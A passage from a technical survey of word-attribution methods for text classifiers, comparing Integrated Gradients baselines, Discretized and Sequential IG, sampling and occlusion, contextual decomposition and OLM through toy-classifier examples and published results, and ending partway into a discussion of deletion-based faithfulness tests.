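Reducing the gap further often makes little difference to the ranking. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) ran IG on DistilBERT with SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Going from 10 steps to 300 cut the gap from 8.1% to 0.7%, but the log-odds score stayed between −0.93 and −0.98. This score measures how much the predicted class's log-probability changes when padding replaces the top-ranked 20% of words. Aghababaei and colleagues also found almost identical results on their deletion tests at 50 steps or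 more. They chose 300 because the gap stopped shrinking noticeably beyond that.

### Zero, padding and mask baselines

For images, a black picture is a natural baseline. A text can be empty, but the classifier still needs a vector in each position, and several vectors could represent a missing word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero, but many baselines meet that condition. The toy classifier outputs 0 at all three of the following baselines, yet the IG scores for "not good" differ:

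| Baseline (n, g) | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), an empty text | −1 | 0 |
| (½, ½), an average text if each word appears half the time | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0), the same values as the text "not" | 0 | −1 |

The scores sum to −1 in every row. In the last row, only "good" changes between the baseline and the input, so it gets the whole −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the all-zero vector as the baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero should represent the least important word. They acknowledge that this vector is not a valid input to a text network. The padding token, which fills short texts up to a fixed length, is a valid input. But Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that training does not adjust its embedding, which may therefore lie close to some words and far from others. Enguehard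 prefers the mask token. BERT is trained to predict random words that this token has replaced, so its embedding should be about equally close to every word. Enguehard concedes that using a trained token seems to conflict with the idea of an uninformative baseline. Another option is the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary.

Baseline names can also mislead. The default baseline in Seldon's software is a row of zeros, but these are token IDs, not embedding coordinates. In the tutorial, ID 0 is the padding token, so the baseline is that token's embedding. Other tokenizers may assign ID 0 to a different token, and Seldon warns users to check.

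Enguehard compared padding and mask baselines on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on three sets of film reviews (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). Replacing padding with the mask token improved IG's comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. On DistilBERT with SST2, it rose from 0.251 to 0.445. The log-odds results are harder to compare because something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. Gradient times input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds score on RoBERTa with SST2 changed from −0.318 to −0.199. On DistilBERT with SST2, however, the comprehensiveness of gradient times input was 0.112 in both sets, which suggests that IG's improvement there came from the baseline.

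Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite with BERTAgent. On tweets, film-review sentences and personal stories, the mask baseline did worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a measure of how well the top-ranked words alone reproduce the output. The gap was small but statistically significant, and the zero, padding and mean baselines performed about equally. The researchers chose the zero baseline because its output was generally closest to zero. BERTAgent predicts a rating rather than a sentiment class, but neither study tested whether this explains the disagreement. Enguehard's advice to use the mask token may therefore not carry over to other classifiers.

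### Discretized IG

Word embeddings are isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so almost no point on a straight line from the baseline to a word's embedding corresponds to a word. The classifier wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles text. Sanyal and Ren measure the problem with the word-approximation error, the average distance from each point on the path to its nearest word embedding.

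Their method, Discretized IG (DIG), bends the path towards real words. It starts at the embedding w of the word in the text and works back to the baseline w′, which is the padding token's embedding:

1. Look up the K words closest to w (500 for the DistilBERT results on SST2).
2. Choose one of them as the anchor.
3. Keep each of the anchor's coordinates that lies between w and w′. Replace the others with the value 1/m of the way from w to w′. The result is the next point on the path.
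4. Repeat from the anchor until there are m points.

Suppose w is (1.0, 0.8), the baseline is (0, 0), m is 10 and the anchor is (0.9, 1.1). The anchor's first coordinate lies between 0 and 1.0, so it stays. Its second coordinate, 1.1, lies outside the range from 0 to 0.8, so 0.72 replaces it, and the next point is (0.9, 0.72). A coordinate's score is the sum, over all points, of its slope at each point times its distance to the next point.

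There are two ways to choose the anchor. The greedy version adjusts every neighbour and picks the one that moves least. MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already between w and w′. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), a later variant, starts from equally spaced points on the straight line, finds the nearest word to each, and then makes the path monotone.

DIG is a path method, so it satisfies implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness. It isn't guaranteed to preserve symmetry, because two coordinates with the same starting and ending values can take different routes through the anchors.

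Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on the same three models and three datasets that Enguehard later used. If we take the better of DIG's two versions for each measure, DIG beat IG in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations on log-odds and sufficiency, and in seven on comprehensiveness. The largest exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where IG did better on all three measures. On DistilBERT with SST2, DIG lowered the word-approximation error from 0.344 to 0.227 and improved the log-odds score from −0.950 to −1.259. People who ranked explanations for 50 sentences from each of two datasets also preferred DIG to IG, though these rankings measure plausibility.

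It is less clear whether closeness to real words causes the improvement. The correlation between word-approximation error and log-odds averaged only 0.32, and Sanyal and Ren computed it from three methods in each combination. On IMDB with DistilBERT, drawing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary gave a log-odds score of −0.834, compared with −0.878 for the best version of DIG and −0.446 for IG, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing a nearby word.

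Adding steps reduces the completeness gap for IG but increases it for DIG, from 2.3% with 10 points to 11.0% with 300, because each extra point makes DIG's path longer instead of dividing it more finely. Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between neighbouring points to reduce the gap. Three rounds cut it from 4.9% to 1.9% at 30 points, but the midpoints generally don't correspond to words, and the log-odds score weakened slightly to −1.181. The search time grows with the number of words times m times K. The search can process words and neighbours in parallel, but it has to find the points on each path one after another.

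### Sequential IG

Both IG and DIG move all the words of a text at once, so the intermediate inputs can combine into sentences with a different meaning. Enguehard's Sequential IG (SIG) moves one word at a time and holds the others fixed. Let x̄ⁱ be the text with only word i replaced by the mask token. The score of coordinate j of word i is

SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ)) / ∂xᵢⱼ ] dα.

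The program adds up the coordinates of each word and divides all the word scores by the same number to normalise them.

SIG keeps implementation invariance, but it satisfies completeness only for each word separately. Before normalisation, the scores of word i's coordinates sum to F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ), which is the occlusion score of word i with the mask token as the replacement. SIG therefore ranks words as occlusion does, apart from numerical error, and the integral is needed only for the scores of individual coordinates. In the toy classifier with a zero baseline, SIG gives the same scores as occlusion, −2 and −1, which do not sum to the output.

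Enguehard also states that SIG does not preserve symmetry between words, but the counterexample is mistaken. It uses two identical words a in a network where F(x₁, x₂) = F(x₂, x₁). Their scores, F(a, a) − F(mask, a) and F(a, a) − F(a, mask), are equal. But symmetry can fail for single coordinates of different words. An example is a network that outputs the product pqr, where p and q belong to one word, r belongs to another, and each goes from 0 to 1. Swapping p and r never changes the output, but SIG gives p a score of ½ and r a score of 1, because q moves together with p.

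The comprehensiveness results on SST2 show how much the comparison between the three methods depends on the baseline. The first number in each cell is for the padding baseline and the second is for the mask token baseline.

| Model | IG | DIG | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 / 0.445 | 0.310 / 0.384 | 0.466 / 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 / 0.405 | 0.249 / 0.263 | 0.398 / 0.440 |
| BERT | 0.235 / 0.345 | 0.292 / 0.287 | 0.393 / 0.392 |

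With padding as the baseline, DIG beats IG on all three models, as Sanyal and Ren had found for the better version of their method. With the mask token, IG beats DIG on all three, and also in the six other combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard concludes that this weakens the case for paths that follow real words. SIG beats IG in seven of the nine combinations with the mask token. But comprehensiveness favours SIG, because it measures the effect of removing words, and SIG scores each word by the effect of removing that word.

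SIG needs a separate integral for every word. SST2 sentences average about 25 words, so SIG with 10 steps takes as many gradient computations as IG with 250. With the number of gradient computations matched, SIG still had higher comprehensiveness than IG on BERT, 0.373 compared with 0.352. Masking the words one at a time would take only 26 runs of the classifier and no gradients. On 2,000 of the longer IMDB reviews, SIG took about five days each for BERT and RoBERTa on one graphics processor.

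Using BERTAgent and a zero baseline, Aghababaei and colleagues did not reproduce SIG's advantage. SIG was better only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. On a collection of very short tweets, SIG took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for IG and about 0.05 for DeepLift. DeepLift did much worse on the deletion tests, however. Given these results, they chose IG.

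### Large language models as classifiers

Decoder language models such as Llama and Mistral, which generate text one token at a time, can classify a text when a prompt asks them for a label. The attribution method then explains the logit of the label word that the model generates. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares IG with other methods in this way on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The paper's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well at finding words whose removal changes the output. No method was consistently best at finding words that preserve the output by themselves.

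A prompt word can raise the logits of both "positive" and "negative", so its score for one label does not show which logit it raises more. Because IG is linear, subtracting the word's score for one label from its score for the other gives its attribution for the difference between the two logits. The developer also has to decide whether the baseline removes the instructions in the prompt. If it does, the instructions can receive part of the total attribution.

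Choosing a baseline is harder for decoder models than for BERT, because many of them have no mask token. Enguehard suggests using padding for GPT-2. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such decoder models never learn to treat padding or a zero vector as missing information, so neither is a good baseline.

Liu and colleagues tested IG with a zero baseline on LLaMA-3.2 1B, which they used to predict whether the subject of a sentence was "liberal" or "conservative". The word "Columbia" was the main reason for "liberal" according to the gradient at the actual input, but IG gave far more weight to the first tokens of the text. Near the baseline, at α of about 0.01, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first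 tokens regardless of what those tokens are. Halfway along the path, the largest gradients often belonged to words such as "and". These inflated scores come from the path, so adding steps would not remove them. But the integral may also have been inaccurate, because they used only 20 steps and the gradients near the baseline were so large.

They then compared IG with gradient times input by deleting top-ranked tokens on six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks were predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. IG did about as well as gradient times input on the Qwen models but much worse on LLaMA-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B. It beat every other method only in translation with Gemma-3 4B, and only when the deleted tokens were replaced with zeros rather than padding. *GrAInS* (2025), however, found IG the most reliable of several gradient methods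 on language and vision-language models. The best method may therefore depend on the model and task.

IG takes longer on larger models, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass. For one short translation example, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass. At that speed, IG would take about 2 seconds with 20 steps and 29 seconds with 300 if the steps ran one after another.

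Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that linear approximations miss too much in decoder models. Their method combines second derivatives (which measure how the gradients change), a measure of how influence passes between tokens across layers, and the information lost when a token is masked. They report more faithful scores than existing methods on several models.

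Masked diffusion language models can use the mask token as a baseline, because they learn to fill in mask tokens at any position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask embedding as the IG baseline for such a model. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the whole prompt to form the baseline and applies IG to the activations of a chosen layer at each stage of generation. The scores sum to the effect of replacing the masks with the prompt.

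## Sampling and occlusion: scoring a word apart from its neighbours

Jin and colleagues developed sampling and occlusion (SOC) because occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score in a sentence containing "not interesting", even though the word may well be positive by itself and only the combination with "not" reverses it. Shapley values don't show this reversal either, since they divide the effect of the phrase between its words. SOC scores words and phrases separately, so the effect of combining words appears as a difference between scores.

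### Non-additivity and context independence

Let φ(p, x) be the score of a phrase p in a text x, where a phrase can be a single word. Jin and colleagues set two conditions:

- Non-additivity: the score of a phrase is not simply the sum of its words' scores.
- Context independence: a phrase gets the same score in every text that contains it, so φ(p, x) = φ(p, x̃) for any two such texts x and x̃.

Non-additivity leaves room for interactions. The reason for context independence comes from game theory, where the gain from joining two groups of players is the value of the joint group minus the value of each group on its own. For two adjacent phrases p₁ and p₂, the interaction is therefore

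φ(p₁p₂) − φ(p₁) − φ(p₂).

If the score of p₁ already includes the effect of standing next to p₂, the subtraction gives the wrong interaction. Occlusion scores include this effect in the toy classifier F(n, g) = g − 2ng. Masking the whole phrase "not good" moves the output from −1 to 0, so the phrase scores −1, while "not" scores −2 and "good" scores −1. The formula then gives −1 + 2 + 1 = +2, although the interaction in the classifier is −2.

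### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, had already scored phrases with contextual decomposition (CD), a method for LSTMs. CD splits every internal value of the network into β, the part due to the phrase alone, and γ, the part that involves any other word. In linear layers, CD applies the same weights to both parts. Where the LSTM multiplies internal values together, CD expands the product and keeps in β only the terms that involve no outside words.

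Writing the toy classifier as g(1 − 2n) shows how the product rule works. For the phrase "good", CD keeps g × 1 and drops g × (−2n), so "good" scores +1. "Not" scores 0 because the only term containing n also contains g. For "not good", CD keeps both terms, so the phrase scores −1. Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score gives the correct interaction, −1 − 1 − 0 = −2.

Activation functions, which bend a layer's output, are harder to split. CD averages the effect of the phrase when the other words are present and when they are absent. Leaving out the network's constant terms, the rule for an activation function σ is

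β′ = ½ [σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½ [σ(β) − σ(0)].

Suppose σ is ReLU and β is 1. Then β′ is 1 when γ is 0, but ½ when γ is −2, because the first bracket is then zero. The same phrase can therefore get different scores in different sentences, so CD fails context independence.

CD still handled phrases better than the word-level methods of its time. In a Yelp review containing the words "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas the older methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Murdoch and colleagues also searched film reviews for long phrases whose sentiment was opposite to that of the whole review. When they added up the IG scores of the words in each phrase, 87% of the positive phrases had a negative total. On a statistic from 0 to 1 that measured how well each method separated positive from negative phrases,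 CD reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and IG 0.33.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended CD to other networks and called the result agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). Their rule for ReLU, β′ = σ(β), does not depend on the other words, but context independence fails again because ACD divides each layer's constant term between β and γ in proportion to their sizes. Suppose the constant is 1 and the phrase contributes 1. If the other words also contribute 1, the phrase gets half of the constant and β is 1.5. If they contribute 3, it gets a quarter and β is 1.25.

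Running the classifier on the phrase alone, which Jin and colleagues call Direct Feed, guarantees that the phrase's score doesn't depend on the neighbouring words. But a fragment such as "of fresh" is very unlike the texts the classifier was trained on, so its output there may be a poor guide to how it treats the same words in a sentence.

### How SOC computes a score

SOC keeps the phrase inside a complete sentence but varies the words around it:

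1. Choose a phrase p.
2. Remove the N words next to p and let a language model fill the gaps, given p and the rest of the text.
3. Run the classifier on the altered text, and again with padding tokens in place of p.
4. Subtract the second output from the first.
5. Repeat K times and average the differences.

As a formula,

φ(p, x) = (1/K) · Σₖ [ s(x₋δ; x̂δ⁽ᵏ⁾) − s(x₋{δ,p}; x̂δ⁽ᵏ⁾; 0ₚ) ], for k = 1, …, K.

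Here s is the classifier's logit, x₋δ is the text without the neighbouring words, x̂δ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th set of sampled neighbours, and 0ₚ is the padding that replaces p. In "The film is very interesting", scoring "very" with N = 1 means resampling "is" and "interesting" and keeping "The film". Jin and colleagues sampled the neighbours from a small LSTM language model that they trained on the classifier's training texts. Collecting real sentences that contain the phrase would work in principle, but most long phrases are too rare.

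Applying SOC to the toy classifier requires knowing how often the language model puts the two words together. Suppose "not" appears in 10% of the samples for "good", and "good" appears in half of the samples for "not". "Good" adds 1 to the output when "not" is absent and subtracts 1 when it is present. "Not" subtracts 2 when "good" is present and otherwise does nothing. The scores are

- "good": 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
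- "not": 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = −1
- "not good": F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = −1
- interaction: −1 − 0.8 − (−1) = −0.8

"Good" now has a positive score and the interaction is correctly negative. But the interaction is less than half its true size, because the averages for the single words include the rest. If "not" accompanies "good" with frequency a, and "good" accompanies "not" with frequency b, the interaction is −2(1 − a − b). It equals the true value of −2 only if the language model never puts the words together, and it is positive if a + b exceeds 1. For two words that always occur together, SOC gives the same scores as occlusion. Context independence only requires a phrase to have the same score everywhere, so a score can satisfy it and still include the effect of words that usually appear with the phrase.

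The scores also depend on the language model. If the model put "not" next to "good" in half the samples instead of 10%, the score of "good" would fall from 0.8 to 0, even if the classifier stayed the same.

Jin and colleagues chose N = 10 and K = 20 as a compromise between quality and speed. Their results improved as N grew and then levelled off, which fits their assumption that words seldom interact with distant ones. Replacing the neighbours with padding instead of sampled words worked much worse. More samples also helped. Twenty is a small number, and in the toy classifier it leaves a standard error of about 0.13 on the score of "good" and 0.22 on the score of "not".

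Scoring each phrase takes 2K runs of the classifier, or 40 with these settings. A 25-word sentence with a binary parse tree has 49 words and phrases to score, so it needs nearly 2,000 runs, compared with 26 for plain occlusion of each word.

In long texts, strong evidence outside the resampled region can keep the output from changing when the phrase is occluded. Jin and colleagues suggest replacing the occlusion step with Shapley values here. They also built sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), a sampling version of CD that averages over sampled neighbours at each activation function instead of only at the output.

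### From phrase scores to a hierarchy

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, includes a parse tree for every sentence. Jin and colleagues scored each phrase in the tree and coloured it by its score. In one negative review, "a breath of fresh air" has a positive score, and the colour changes higher up the tree, where the phrase joins the rest of the sentence. The toy classifier's tree has scores of 0.8 and −1 at the bottom and −1 at the top.

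Where no parse tree exists, the hierarchy has to come from the scores themselves. Singh and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this purpose:

1. Score every word and put the words in a queue.
2. Take out the highest-scoring item, along with any others close to it, and add them to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each of these by one adjacent word to form candidate phrases.
4. Put the candidates in the queue, ranked by the candidate's score minus the score of the phrase it extends.
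5. Repeat from step 2 until the hierarchy includes all the words.

*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), a later review of ACD, describes this as hierarchical clustering that uses the interaction score to decide which phrases to join.

The score in that review differs from the interaction defined above because it subtracts only the original phrase's score, not the added word's. With the SOC scores, extending "good" to "not good" gives −1 − 0.8 = −1.8, but extending "not" to "not good" gives −1 − (−1) = 0.

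The algorithm works with any method that scores phrases, so SOC can replace CD. A hierarchy can also locate an error. Singh and colleagues show a negative review that an LSTM classified as positive. ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, and the mistake appeared only where the two phrases joined, which a list of word scores could not have shown.

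Jin and colleagues used the same algorithm to extract rules from classifiers trained on TACRED, where the task is to name the relation between two entities in a sentence. By applying a threshold to SCD scores, they recovered "a sister" followed by a person's name as a pattern for siblings. CD missed this pattern in the same sentence.

### Correlations on three datasets

Jin and colleagues first tested sampling and occlusion in 2019, using a one-layer LSTM and a fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, Yelp reviews and TACRED. They measured how well the method's scores correlated with two references. The word correlation uses the coefficients of a linear bag-of-words model, which gives each word one fixed weight and ignores word order. The phrase correlation, available only for SST-2, uses people's sentiment ratings of each phrase in the parse trees. The classifiers were not trained on these phrase ratings.

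The table shows the results on SST-2. GradSHAP combines IG with Shapley values, and the corpus average replaces the language model's samples with real sentences from the training data.

| Method | BERT, word | BERT, phrase | LSTM, word | LSTM, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| Direct Feed | 0.201 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.559 |
| GradSHAP | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
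| CD | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.623 | 0.473 |
| ACD | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.186 |
| Corpus average | 0.522 | 0.474 | 0.727 | 0.496 |
| SCD | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.715 | 0.566 |
| SOC | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.723 | 0.565 |

SOC has a clear lead on BERT, where its phrase correlation is 0.663, compared with 0.599 for GradSHAP and 0.408 for occlusion. On the LSTM, it is barely ahead of Direct Feed on phrases. Its advantage also varies on the other datasets. With BERT, SOC's word correlation on Yelp is 0.697, compared with 0.378 for occlusion, but on TACRED the gap is much smaller, with SOC at 0.798 and occlusion at 0.765. With the LSTM on Yelp, Direct Feed (0.791) scores higher than SOC (0.768).

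### What the correlations measure

Murdoch and colleagues introduced the word correlation on the grounds that researchers generally treat the coefficients of an accurate linear model as a gold standard for interpretability. But a bag-of-words model gives "good" the same weight in "not good" as in "very good". The word correlation therefore favours methods whose scores vary little with context, whether or not the classifier's use of the word varies. The corpus average had the highest word correlation in four of the six model-dataset combinations, including 0.909 for the LSTM on Yelp.

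The measure can also miss serious faults. In Murdoch and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, IG's word correlation was 0.724, close to CD's 0.758, although IG gave negative scores to most of the positive phrases in negative reviews.

Averaging over contexts may not fully explain SOC's lead, however. Jin and colleagues also averaged each method's scores for a word over all its occurrences in the 2,210 test sentences. If SOC did better only because it averages, this should have helped occlusion catch up. With BERT, occlusion's word correlation rose only from 0.22 to 0.29, while SOC's stayed at 0.63. But many words occur only a few times in a test set of that size, so the averaging may have covered too few contexts to settle the question.

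The phrase correlation has a different weakness. It measures plausibility, because it compares the scores with people's judgements. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, points out that a correct explanation of a wrong decision can highlight features that no expert would choose. This is less of a problem on SST-2, where BERT classified 92% of the sentences correctly and probably treats most phrases roughly as people do. A method whose scores agree with people's judgements is therefore more believable there, but the correlation can't show whether the method measures the classifier better or is biased towards the expected answer.

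In another experiment, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual sentences and also on single words with inverted labels, so that "good" alone was negative. The LSTM's accuracy did not suffer, but Direct Feed's word correlation fell to −0.38, while SOC's stayed above 0.60. Direct Feed's scores correctly reflected how the classifier treated single words. The experiment shows that this treatment can be irrelevant to how the classifier handles sentences, and that SOC avoids the problem.

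### The trust rankings

Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations of the same prediction by how much each made them trust the model, with 4 for the best and 1 for the worst. For BERT on SST-2, SOC ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD came first and ranked significantly above CD and Direct Feed (p < 10⁻⁶).

The procedure came from Singh and colleagues, whose participants were eleven graduate students with some training in machine learning. The students ranked explanations only for predictions that the classifier got right. Under those conditions, people will trust an explanation that highlights the words they expect, whether or not the classifier used those words.

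Singh and colleagues also asked participants to identify the more accurate of two models from their explanations, a task with a right answer. One model was accurate, and the other was a copy with a quarter of its weights scrambled. On film reviews, only CD and ACD helped participants do better than guessing, and the difference between the two was not significant. This task gives better evidence than the trust ranking that explanations carry information about the model, but Jin and colleagues adopted the trust ranking. Their result supports SOC's plausibility but does not establish whether it is faithful to the model.

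### Average behaviour and single decisions

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes theirs a "global explanation problem", about how a classifier behaves on average. They respond that the hierarchy leads back to the individual text. Longer phrases leave fewer neighbours to resample, and scoring the whole text involves no sampling. In a binary tree, the word scores and all the interactions add up to the score of the whole text. For "not good", the sum is 0.8 − 1 − 0.8 = −1.

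This defence works for the full hierarchy but not for the word scores alone, which sum to −0.2 in the example. Someone deciding which word to delete from "not good" to make the output less negative might keep "good" because SOC gives it a positive score. But deleting it would raise the output from −1 to 0, as its occlusion score indicates. SOC measures how the classifier treats "good" on average in the sentences where it usually occurs, and this average can hide odd handling of the word in one particular sentence.

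For some purposes, the average is the relevant score. For example, a developer who wants a hate-speech classifier to rely less on the names of social groups is concerned with many contexts. *Reproducibility Report* (2021) re-examines the use of SOC as a training penalty for this purpose.

A larger N moves a score further from the single text towards the average. With N = 0, SOC is plain occlusion. If N = 10 counts words on each side, as in the example with "very", SOC resamples most or all of a typical SST-2 sentence.

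### Resampling the occluded word itself

SOC samples the neighbours but still replaces the phrase with padding. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, instead leave the neighbours unchanged and resample the occluded word, because deleting a word can make the text ungrammatical. Suppose a classifier correctly calls "It's a masterpiece" positive but treats any ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word would then change the output a lot, whether or not the word carries sentiment, while deleting words from a negative review would change nothing.

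Their method, OLM (for occlusion and language modelling), compares the original prediction with the average prediction over likely replacements:

r(xᵢ) = f(x) − Σ p(x̂ᵢ | rest of the text) · f(x with x̂ᵢ in place of xᵢ).

Here f is the probability of a class, and the sum runs over the words x̂ᵢ that a language model might put in position i. OLM satisfies implementation invariance and linearity. Harbecke and Alt add an axiom, class zero-sum, which requires a word's scores for all the classes to sum to zero. OLM satisfies this axiom because the class probabilities always sum to 1, but the axiom rules out completeness.

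We can apply the same formula to the toy classifier's output, with the frequencies used for SOC. Given "good", the language model restores "not" 10% of the time and otherwise leaves it out. Given "not", it restores "good" half the time.

| Method | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −2 | −1 |
| OLM | −1.8 | −0.5 |
| CD | 0 | +1 |
| SOC | −1 | +0.8 |

OLM still gives "good" a negative score, so it does not address the fault that led to SOC. In this example, it only shrinks each occlusion score by the probability that the language model restores the original word.

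With a richer vocabulary, a word's score depends on the words that replace it. Harbecke applied OLM to "good film, but very glum", which RoBERTa classified as positive with a probability of 98%. "Glum" received a positive score because the language model replaced it with "bad" in 26 of 100 samples, which reduced the probability of "positive" to 0.3%. Deleting "good" changed the prediction by 0.98, but no word's OLM score exceeded 0.57, since many replacements for "good" were also positive.

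OLM's scores differed considerably from those of plain deletion, with an average correlation of 0.60 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA, where the classifier decides whether a sentence is grammatical. The choice of replacement therefore affects the scores, but we can't tell from these correlations which choice is better.

Using BERT to supply the replacements was also a weakness on CoLA, because BERT tends to produce grammatical sentences and so often repaired the ungrammatical ones. Words in ungrammatical sentences scored 0.275 on average, compared with 0.038 in grammatical ones. SOC's samples can be unrepresentative in the same way, although Jin and colleagues reduced the risk by training their language model on the classifier's own data.

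Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, raise a more basic objection to resampling. They tested Input Marginalization (Kim and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same average as OLM but compares log-odds. If the language model is nearly certain of the original word, almost every sample restores it and the score is close to zero, regardless of the classifier. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so an OLM score for that word would have to lie between -0.0003 and 0.0003. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final-layer weights three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero.

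Harbecke accepts this consequence because a word that the context already determines adds almost no information to the text. But a classifier can rely on "hot" even if a reader could have guessed it, and OLM would not detect that reliance. SOC avoids this particular problem because padding always removes the word.

Pham and colleagues also found that the original evidence for Input Marginalization came from a biased test. The test replaces the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, as the method itself does, and measures how far the prediction falls. On SST-2, Input Marginalization scored 0.492 on this test and plain deletion scored 0.507, where lower is better. When the test deleted words instead, deletion scored better, with 0.424 against 0.473 for Input Marginalization. They also retrained the classifier on texts without their top-ranked words. Deletion did significantly better when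 10% of the words were missing, and the other comparisons showed no significant difference.

Realistic replacements did help LIME, which removes about half of the words at once. Filling those gaps with BERT's suggestions, as Pham and colleagues did, consistently improved LIME in the retraining tests, though not in agreement with human highlights. Similarly, Jin and colleagues found that sampling the neighbours worked much better than padding them, but found no evidence that also resampling the phrase improved SOC. Both results may arise because a classifier can cope with one missing word but not with many.

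## Tests of whether the top-ranked tokens are the ones the classifier uses

We can check any score for the toy classifier against its formula. A trained network has millions of weights and no formula a person could read, so researchers test attribution rankings indirectly. They delete the top-ranked tokens and measure how much the output changes, or they train a classifier to rely on a planted word and check whether the method ranks that word highly.

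### Deletion tests

The most common deletion measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for a text x, r the top-ranked tokens, and x∖r the text without them. Then

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the top-ranked tokens by themselves should nearly reproduce the original probability.

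In the toy classifier, the logit of "positive" for "not good" is −1, which gives the negative class a probability of 0.73. "Good" alone gives it 0.27 and "not" alone gives it 0.50. If a method may pick only one token, the results are

| Top-ranked token | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 | 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 |
| "good" | 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 | 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 |

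The token "not" does better on both measures. IG ranks it first when the baseline is an empty text, but ranks "good" first when the baseline is (1, 0), so the tests can detect a poor choice of baseline.

The two measures can also disagree. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if a review contains "great" or "superb", and 0.5 otherwise. In a review with both words, removing "great" leaves the probability at 0.9, so its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result short of a negative one. Keeping only "great" also leaves the probability at 0.9, so its sufficiency is 0, which is the best result.

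These tests require choosing how many tokens to remove. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average length of the human rationales in the dataset or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also ran both tests on random scores, because removing any half of a text is likely to change the prediction.

For a classifier with an LSTM on top of BERT, average comprehensiveness on film reviews was 0.19 for LIME, 0.14 for the plain gradient, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. Attention agreed best with the human rationales, even though LIME did best on both deletion measures. On FEVER, where the classifier checks claims against source texts, LIME again did well, but attention (0.12) and the gradient (0.14) were no better than random scores (0.12) on sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues did not test IG or SOC.

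High comprehensiveness shows that removing the top-ranked tokens together changes this classifier's output. It does not test the order within the group, and the output may have changed for a reason other than the loss of evidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this second weakness. It adds a program that detects whether the classifier's input is a complete text or one of the test's cut-down versions, and adjusts the output only for the cut-down versions. On a dataset of articles about medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

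A developer would have to build such a program deliberately, but the result still makes it risky to compare comprehensiveness between two classifiers, as studies of explanation-driven training often do. If training changes how a classifier handles incomplete text, its comprehensiveness can rise without any improvement in the attribution scores.

### Masking and retraining

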